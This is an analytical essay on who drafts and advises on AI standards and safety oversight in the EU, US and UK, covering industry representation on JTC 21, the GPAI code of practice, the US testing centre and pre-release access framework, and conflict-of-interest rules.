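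That wording leaves some gaps. Someone could join the panel straight after leaving a developer, or join a developer as soon as their term ended. It doesn't mention shares, though a declaration of interests ought to reveal them. It is also unclear how it treats a professor whose university, rather than the professor, has a contract with a company. These ties would matter much more if the panel's figures became binding rather than advisory.

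The panel mostly deals with general-purpose models. The European Commission's call for applicants, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), lists the panel's subjects as systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

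The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90 of the AI Act. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter duties on systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it may investigate by demanding documents, testing the model itself or appointing experts, including panel members, to test it. It can ultimately require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

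| | Fishery scientific committee | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The council it advises | The European Commission |
| Ties to industry | Members disclose interests, but the voting bar doesn't cover them | No job or contract with an AI provider during the term; public declarations |
| What it produces | A maximum catch for each stock | Advice and alerts about general-purpose models |
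| Effect | The council may not set a higher limit | The Commission decides whether to act |

The scientists on the panel have no veto, and they also have no say over most of what JTC 21 writes, because that committee's standards cover high-risk systems. The Commission staff who assess finished standards can block them, but they check the text against the Act, which contains few numbers.

The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, can also only advise. AI safety institutes are closer to the fishery councils' scientists in staff and testing, but they generally rely on developers for access and cannot stop a standards committee from choosing a weaker test.

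The Commission could combine these powers without creating a new kind of body. It could ask the panel, or a similar one for high-risk systems, to recommend pass marks for a few measurable harms, and then apply them when deciding which standards to cite. It would probably have to adopt the figures as its own, because EU case law since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 limits its power to delegate discretionary decisions to outside bodies. Sixty experts on two-year terms couldn't do all the testing, so the Commission would have to pay for permanent staff, and developers would have to let those staff run their own tests.

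## AI standards committees and codes: who drafts, and what changed in the text

Whether JTC 21 needs limits like these depends partly on who writes its standards, but neither the committee nor its parent bodies publish a list of members. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count the members by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and adding people whom other users' posts clearly described as taking part. It found a few more on conference pages and in speakers' profiles.

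Of the 143 people identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29 presumably include staff of standards bodies and public authorities. Industry's share is smaller than on the fishery councils, where fishing interests hold about three quarters of the appointed seats.

### How reliable the count is

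The campaigners say that their list is incomplete and that they couldn't confirm every claim of membership, although several people involved told them it looked accurate. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts had registered. Suppose the true number was 200 and everyone on the list was a member. The industry share would then be between 39 per cent, if none of the missing 57 people worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 per cent, if all of them did. Industry therefore has a large presence on the committee, but the count doesn't prove that it has a majority.

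Some groups probably advertise their membership of JTC 21 more than others, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think so. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win clients by mentioning the committee on LinkedIn, while a civil servant has little to gain. That would make consultancies look more numerous than they are.

The European Commission's account of who sits on JTC 21 has changed. In January 2025 it accepted that industry was still the majority, and added that civil society had many more experts there than on committees for other safety laws. A year later, citing a questionnaire that the committee's Inclusiveness task group sent to members in March 2025, it said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on the standards bodies' online platform, which outsiders can't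 open.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because the result depends heavily on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory groups the 24 consultants in its count with industry. If they were all classed as independents, 89 of the 143 people, or 62 per cent, would fall outside the company group. It therefore matters how the questionnaire sorted consultants, and who answered it.

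Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. These consultants are hard to classify because neither firm has to tell the other members who its clients are. Ernst & Young had also assessed draft standards for the Commission under other laws. When the campaigners raised this, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

The head count gives only weak support to the claim that American technology giants dominate JTC 21. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about a tenth of the people they identified. Most European companies, though, had only one person there. Critics who say a few companies dominate are mostly talking about how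 active those companies' employees are.

### National committees and the international one

National bodies cast the votes on JTC 21's standards, so the national "mirror" committees, where each country agrees its position, matter at least as much. A few publish their membership lists. The next table shows what the campaigners found in three of them, along with the JTC 21 sample and the most recent ISO figures they could find, which date from 2004 and cover ISO standards in general.

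| Committee | People listed | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (sample) | 143 | 38%, plus 17% from consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not given | Fewer members than the branches of Philips |
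| ISO standards, 2004 | Not given | About half, with consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

Civil society is weaker in the national committees that vote on standards than in the European committee that drafts them. But trade unions and consumer groups can have a say in a vote only through the national committees.

Even these lists don't show who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told the campaigners that in practice about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. If one of those writers works for a developer, that developer employs at least a fifth of the people drafting, however many professors are on the list.

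Microsoft staff regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require delegation heads to present the position their national committee has agreed, but the heads still have some discretion. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one anonymous JTC 21 expert said.

Another told the campaigners they had seen people from seven countries make the same point, then realised that all of them had the same line manager. This is an anecdote from someone who can't be questioned. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case on the record, in which an expert from one country defended a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country.

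The campaigners also object that Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary meeting in February 2024 and that Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that a different national body hosts each meeting and chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Who hosts or sponsors the meetings seems less important than who drafts the text.

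Nobody has published recent membership figures for SC 42, the international AI committee. People who sit on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that SC 42 consists almost entirely of large technology companies. Public information covers only the leading roles, but it fits that description. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia ran some of its working groups. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of its projects in autumn 2024. More than a third of the projects closely resembled an ISO/IEC standard, and company employees had edited six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor. JTC 21 therefore often starts from a text that a company's employee has edited.

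### Who runs the working groups

The convenor of each of JTC 21's five working groups judges whether the members have reached consensus, and so has more influence than an ordinary member.

The group that produced the quality management standard, EN 18286, also handles risk management and conformity assessment. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded bodies. This counts, at least formally, against the idea that large developers run the committee. But small firms also build AI systems and may want light rules for the same reason large ones do.

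The trade unions lead the Inclusiveness task group. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. It says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental body mostly follows the work from a distance.

Together, these four bodies receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for all their standards work, of which AI is only a small part. Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million and the trade unions €366,000. The Commission's evaluation found that the grants mostly offset the cost of taking part, but people who do the work are less satisfied. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said combining everyone's feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job, and a member of another non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents.

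### What the committee keeps private

JTC 21 publishes more than most standards committees. Besides the dashboard, it has a website, a LinkedIn group and an "inclusiveness" newsletter that the trade unions coordinate, with about 500 subscribers. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national body during the public enquiry. Everything before the enquiry stays internal, including agendas, working documents and experts' comments.

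The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevent it from publishing the minutes and participant lists. Copyright may well protect a draft, but a list of employers isn't a creative work. Data protection is a better reason, though members could consent to publication when they join.

The Commission later added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members. That could be true of a nearly finished draft, which some firms might use instead of buying the standard. But releasing minutes seems unlikely to reduce sales.

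### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on quality management. The Commission replied in August that it didn't hold them. The campaigners could have asked the Commission to review that answer, but they had already complained to the European Ombudsman in July.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their employers. The Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho thought this difficult to reconcile with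 recent case law.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, partly on how they have helped small firms and civil society to take part. But it maintained that the standards bodies' rules of procedure are for them to decide, and it rejected the campaigners' main proposal, to give standards committees rules like those of the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of the expertise it needs.

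This is a good objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but the campaigners also asked for members' affiliations to be published, which doesn't require a ban. Fishery council members with a conflict keep their seats if they disclose it. The Commission's only answer on publishing the membership was that someone would first have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wasn't satisfied either. Anjinho's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work, but requested a meeting about what it could legally do to make the standards bodies more open. Anjinho noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards. The Court has not decided whether the public interest could also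 require releasing minutes and lists of participants.

According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration in a decision on 25 November, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their standards properly before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

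The Commission doesn't have to follow the Ombudsman's proposals, but it could act on them through the requests it writes to start each harmonised standard. Its AI request already required reports on who takes part, so the next one could probably require a public list of experts and their employers.

### Three and a half years for one standard

The Commission asked for standards on ten aspects of AI. EN 18286 covers one of them, and it took almost 41 months from the request to the Official Journal. The stages took roughly this long:

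| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to approval of the project | May 2023 to October 2024 | 17 |
| Drafting, up to the public enquiry | October 2024 to October 2025 | 12 |
| Enquiry, revision, vote and adoption | October 2025 to July 2026 | 8 |
| The Commission's assessment and citation | July to October 2026 | 3 |

The longest stage was the time before the project formally began. Corporate Europe Observatory heard that a fight over the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, held up the work for more than a year, and the timing is consistent with that account. It is equally consistent with the committee waiting for the AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024, two months before JTC 21 approved the project. Before the Act became law, the committee would have been writing a standard for a law whose wording could still change.

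The Commission is partly responsible for the delay, since it sent its first request while the Act was still under negotiation and had to replace it in 2025. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, it emphasized problems inside JTC 21, saying that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with them. It also said it might publish guidance to fill the gap, but had no plans for common specifications.

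In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

Hallensleben, the chair, offered a partial explanation, telling the campaigners that many participants would rather have standards based on best practice than enforceable requirements. Another expert said more bluntly that requirements cost industry a lot of money. Experts who don't want binding requirements will tend to produce drafts that can't be used to show compliance with a law, and the Commission will send those drafts back. This can take a long time even if nobody is stalling on purpose.

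CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 by letting a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts before the full working groups commented, and by allowing a standard to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. These changes weaken consensus, as critics complained, and give more power to whoever is in the small group, so the missing list of employers matters more than before.

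On 8 July 2026, four days before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, calculates that providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, gained 16 months. The deadline for the remaining high-risk systems is now August 2028.

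A provider that expected to spend €300,000 a year on compliance saves about €400,000 over those 16 months. Every competitor with the same duties saves too, so the fishery recusal rule would not cover this kind of shared gain. The saving gives companies a motive for delay, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

### The code of practice, draft by draft

Changes in wording are easier to trace in the code of practice for general-purpose models, because the public could read each draft. The code is also a rough test of the idea that developers should advise while others decide, since independent chairs wrote the text.

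The AI Office invited model providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting and gave everyone else a supporting role. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained mainly that the companies had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without other stakeholders. The campaigners thought this made the process at least as friendly to industry as a standards committee. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, who also chaired a working group, argued that the code would make companies, most of them non-European, follow some basic rules and reduce risks that the companies are "uniquely placed to address". That is a good reason to consult the companies, but it doesn't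 explain why nobody else could listen, although a company may speak more freely about an unreleased model when its critics aren't in the room. The chairs could have dealt with both concerns by publishing a list of what the companies asked for.

The first draft came out in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The final text followed in July, about two months after the deadline in the Act. One of the clearest changes concerns systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that providers of the most capable models must assess.

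| Version | Systemic risks on the main list | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Among other risks for companies to consider |
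| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Falls under risks to fundamental rights, which companies consider when they look for further systemic risks |

Anyone can verify the change by comparing the drafts. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the change because they thought it made protection against such harms optional.

The claim that developers caused discrimination to be moved off the main list of risks is an allegation. They had a motive, since a provider must assess each risk on that list for every model the rules cover. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old program that sorts job applications can also discriminate on a large scale. The chairs therefore had a legal reason to make the change, whatever the companies wanted. Four other risks that are expensive to assess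 stayed on the list. Establishing capture would require evidence that the companies asked for the change and that the chairs made it because they asked.

Meta refused to sign the finished code, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. These decisions don't settle whether the code is weak, since a company can refuse sensible rules or accept weak ones because they are weak.

Some of the final wording is loose. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and a company could claim to meet most of it with an organisation chart and a training day. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible "appropriate" money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

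The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by its digital department in October, interprets this commitment using the methods lawyers apply to legislation and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. By then the code was more than a year old, and the rules for general-purpose AI models had been enforceable since 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

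Vague wording is less worrying in the code than in a standard for high-risk systems. The AI Office, a public body, supervises the providers of general-purpose models directly and can insist on its own reading of the code, whereas most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance.

### One clause: what counts as a risk

People outside the standards system can't compare successive drafts of EN 18286, as readers of the code did, because JTC 21 doesn't publish its early drafts or the comments on them. The best-documented change is between the international standard and the European one, and it concerns the definition of one word.

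ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives can include profit. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Suppose a company discovers that its hiring software wrongly rejects 300 qualified women a year, and that a fix would cost €400,000. It estimates a 5 per cent chance of losing a €2 million lawsuit, so the expected cost of doing nothing is €100,000. If only the company's own objectives count, leaving the software alone looks like good risk management. Under the Act's definition, the risk is the harm to the 300 women, whatever the fix costs. The company may still argue that the remaining risk is "acceptable", the word used in Article 9 of the Act, but its argument has to address the harm to the women.

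The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 over this difference. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the ISO definition in SC 42 until the European committee had to write a standard for a law.

ISO had used the same idea in its general risk management standards for more than a decade, in fields unrelated to AI, so AI developers did not invent the definition to weaken the Act. They allegedly pushed for a text that contained it, but the evidence for this comes mostly from anonymous sources.

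The same expert alleged more broadly that lobbying by technology companies often keeps ISO/IEC standards at the level of recommendations. This would be fairly easy to test if the drafts and comments of SC 42 and JTC 21 were open. Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so a researcher could count how often one became the other between drafts and check the comments to see who had asked for the change.

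ISO/IEC 42001 did influence the European system. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), firms that already follow the international standard can use a mapping between their existing system and their duties under the AI Act. Microsoft, which has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Copilot, could benefit from that, and so could any small firm with the same certificate. The mapping saves work without changing what the law requires. If a developer asked for it, this is probably the kind of influence a standards committee should welcome.

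## Safety institutes, advisory panels and government boards

Standards committees publish a finished text that outsiders can compare with the law. Safety institutes and government boards mostly produce advice, test results and private feedback, so it is harder to trace what developers have changed. In the United States, the legal form of the arrangement largely determines who may advise the government and whether they must do so in public.

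### The American institute's changing job

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST 2025). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's official page of the same name describes the centre's current role.

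The centre is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The same small office also helps industry write voluntary standards, guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and works for American dominance of international standards.

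The center has few resources for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the top salary that Mueller and Yoo quote for new AI PhDs, the whole budget would pay about twelve people. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now doubles as acting director.

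According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration also planned in October to have three senior officials from the centre report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move might bring the centre more prominence and money. Political control would become capture if companies used it to get findings changed, but there is no public evidence that they have.

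### Who belongs to the consortium

Outside organisations mostly work with NIST, the centre's parent agency, through a consortium. Its first member list, from NIST (2024), includes Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as the safety tester Apollo Research and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. The consortium grew to more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI, and invited new members.

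Members sign the standard research agreement that federal laboratories use to work with outsiders. NIST expects members to contribute expertise, models, data, products or facilities, and selects applicants with complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis. Applicants have to describe in the letter what they will contribute, but not what they stand to gain from the work.

The consortium's terms are less open than they used to be. NIST promised in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) that the work would be "open and transparent". Now only qualifying applicants get the agreement template, and only members get the complete list of activities. The 1986 law behind these agreements also lets an agency withhold commercially sensitive results from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years.

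One of the consortium's six task groups writes "zero drafts", thorough early versions of standards that NIST then submits to private standards bodies. A developer could therefore help write a zero draft, support it in the American delegation to SC 42 and defend it again when JTC 21 considers the international text. The earlier dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 showed how much a starting text can matter. A zero draft could also be better than one written by a single company's employee, since unions and academics with enough staff can join the task group.

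### When American law requires balance and open meetings

If NIST had asked the same companies to sit as a panel and recommend a policy, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would probably have applied. The Act covers groups with outside members that a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice. It requires:

- a published charter, which normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it
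- a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform
- advance notice of meetings, which the public can attend unless a legal exception applies, for instance for classified material
- minutes, and public access to the committee's papers
- a federal official who attends every meeting and can end it.

The Act doesn't cover every conversation with industry. Its regulations exclude groups that only exchange information or whose members each give their own opinion. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in 1989, when it held that the Justice Department could consult an American Bar Association committee about judicial nominees without triggering the Act. A research consortium falls outside the Act if its members do joint research and don't give the agency collective advice. That condition fits building a test together better than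 it fits writing a draft standard.

NIST has experience of the other model through the National AI Advisory Committee, which it supported and which Congress ordered in the 2020 law that set up the national AI programme. The committee's first vice-chair was James Manyika of Google, so the Act did not keep developers out, but it did let the public see who the members were and watch them deliberate.

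Congress exempted the fishery councils from the Act, but it wrote similar duties into fisheries law, including public notice, open meetings and minutes. Neither set of rules applies to the consortium.

### Conflicts of interest on an advisory committee

The ethics rules depend on whether a member serves as an individual expert or as a representative. Someone appointed for their own judgement usually becomes a "special government employee", a category for people who work no more than 130 days a year, and the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to them. It doesn't apply to representatives, who are appointed to speak for a company or an industry and are not government employees. The government expects them to be biased. An agency can therefore avoid most of the ethics rules by classifying a member as a representative.

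The conflict-of-interest law has gaps even for individual experts. It covers only a "particular matter", which must focus on specific parties or a distinct group such as an industry, so it doesn't apply to broad advice on science policy. An exemption also lets a committee member who works for a company advise on general rules that affect the employer in the same way as the rest of its class. As with the disproportionate-benefit test on the fishery councils, members can therefore take part in decisions that benefit their whole industry, including changes that benefit every AI developer at once.

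The rules are stricter on shares than on jobs. When advising on a general rule, a member can disregard up to $25,000 of publicly traded shares in one affected company, if all such holdings total no more than $50,000. Above either limit, the member must sell, stay out of the matter or get a waiver, which the appointing official may grant if the need for the member's services outweighs the conflict. These limits would cover an academic with $2 million of stock in a developer, whom a 10 per cent rule would miss. They would be a sensible model for an AI standards committee, although waivers weaken them.

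### Two boards of chief executives

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had 22 members when it began in April 2024. Thirteen came from companies, ten of them technology firms, six came from universities and civil society, and three were public officials. The department set up the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that allows the Secretary to exempt an advisory body from the rules on balance and open meetings, so the Secretary could choose how to balance its membership.

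In November 2024 the board produced a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. The framework shows what the board asked of developers, but not which members proposed clauses or had them removed. The board ended two months later. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it, and the department then ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

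The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Its first 13 members under the present administration, named in March 2026, were mostly technology executives and investors. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Lisa Su of AMD. The physicist John Martinis was one of the few with a career in academic research. President Trump has since commissioned a report from the council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News.

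The council's membership suggests that a legal duty of balance doesn't guarantee much. The Act lets the appointing authority decide which points of view count, and courts have disagreed about whether they can judge the result. A president could say that chipmakers, software companies and investors are a balanced group. The open-meeting rule is more useful because the council must normally discuss and adopt its report in public, but a subgroup that reports to the full council can usually draft in private.

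The executives' knowledge would improve a report on AI risks. But Zuckerberg and Brin would be judging the risks of products on which much of their wealth depends, and few members would be able to contradict them on the technical details.

### Advisers to the British institute and the EU's forum

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, who agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, a stricter condition than any the fishery councils impose. The taskforce's external advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later became head of AI safety at the American institute. No board member worked for a leading developer at the time.

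The institute recruited people with industry knowledge instead. It advertised that it had hired senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both. People who leave a company for good no longer take instructions from it, although some may still hold shares or hope to return. Secondments are riskier because a secondee normally stays employed by the home organisation and goes back after a year or two. The Civil Service Code requires secondees to act impartially, but if their employer is a developer, their next promotion depends on people whose product they have been testing. An institute that takes secondees from developers should publish their names and keep them off tests of their employer's models.

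In February 2025 the British government also changed its institute's name and remit, replacing "Safety" with "Security" and saying that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. Britain has no general statute on advisory committees like the American one, so ministers mostly decide how openly the institute's advisers work.

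Article 67 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests on the Act's advisory forum, and to balance small firms against larger ones within the commercial group. Members serve for two years, or four at most. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Its members are there to represent interests, so the law relies on balance rather than recusal. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, excludes anyone who works for an AI provider.

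CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats on the forum, and the Commission must consult it when preparing a request for AI standards. The bodies that receive the request therefore also advise on what it should contain. Their advice can help the Commission write a request they can carry out, but they also have an interest in an undemanding one.

| Body | Must the membership be balanced? | Must it meet in public? | Main conflict-of-interest rule |
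|---|---|---|---|
| US advisory committee, such as the president's science council | Yes, by law | Yes, with exceptions | Criminal law for individual experts, with exemptions and waivers; not for representatives |
| Homeland Security AI board (2024–25) | No | No | The same distinction between experts and representatives |
| NIST consortium | No, first come, first served | No | None for members beyond their research agreement |
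| US testing agreement | Not applicable | No | Ethics law covers the government's staff, not the developer's |
| British institute's advisers | No | No | Government appointment rules |
| EU advisory forum | Yes, by law | No, but it must publish an annual report | Members openly represent interests |

### What a seat count misses

An institute can test an unreleased model only if someone provides it, and in Britain and the United States developers have chosen whether to do so. Counting developers' seats at the British institute would miss this influence and suggest that industry has almost none.

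The first American agreements date from August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. ANSI (2024) reported that the institute also planned to send both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since renegotiated those agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, and in May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions matter for testing dangerous capabilities, because a tester can learn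 little about a model's knowledge of a virus if the model refuses to discuss it. Only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version.

In its first year, Britain's safety institute had no legal power to require access to developers' models. Several leading companies had promised at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to deepen the government's access. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test models before release, and that Google DeepMind had gone furthest towards doing so.

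Suppose a developer gives a safety institute a model 30 days before release, and the institute publishes a critical report. Next time the developer might allow ten days, or supply only the version that customers will get, without having to object or explain. Staff who expect this may soften a report without being asked. The record would show that the developer had no seat and no vote, and the softening would be very hard to distinguish from honest caution about an uncertain result.

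Fishery scientists depend less on industry for information than AI bodies do, because they have the government's own surveys as well as fishers' reports. Among the AI bodies, the European Commission comes closest to this, because it can demand access to general-purpose models.

The centre's recent publications fit this account, but they also have another explanation. In June 2026 the White House told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. NIST still lists new guidance and assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, so the Associated Press slightly overstates the change when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The public can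 therefore read the centre's findings about a foreign competitor but not its latest findings about the American companies that have testing agreements.

Part of the reason is that Z.ai publishes its model weights, so anyone can download and test them without permission. The centre also has an explicit instruction to assess adversaries' systems. Whatever the reason, American developers benefit because customers see official criticism only of their rivals.

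### The framework for access before release

The order that prompted the pause was the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It told several agencies to design, with AI developers, a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to powerful models. Under the order, it should work roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold for them.
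2. A developer can ask whether a model in development crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting others.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

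The order requires confidentiality and protection for the developers' intellectual property. It also states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Developers helped to design the process that would examine them, which resembles ordinary industry rule-making except that the public can't see the result.

The administration finished the framework around 1 August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.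 The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

In a letter of 30 October, the government also refused to release records on its AI testing framework, as The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a model. The government withheld the framework and the messages on national security grounds. It said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which are also commercial secrets.

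Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the classified tests would help attackers and let developers train models to pass them, and naming the companies with early access would show attackers whom to target. Neither reason explains why the government can't say what a participating developer has to do. The government could presumably remove a few sensitive lines from a seven-page document and still inform the public, although it says it can't release any part separately.

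The messages also suggest that developers' customers have an advantage in getting early access. A hospital that already buys from the right AI company may get a powerful security tool before one that doesn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for setting no criteria for trusted partners and proposes that NIST publish some. It also criticises the order for letting the NSA's director help both to set the threshold and to decide which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests, while the agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. This is close to what the scientific committees do for the fishery councils,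 and the centres already have the secure buildings and technical staff.

Critics disagree about who has power over whom. Allen argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If they are right, developers and the government depend on each other, and the bigger danger may be that the government favours some companies at others' expense. That could still be capture, by a few developers rather than the whole industry, but nobody can check while the terms and the participants are secret.

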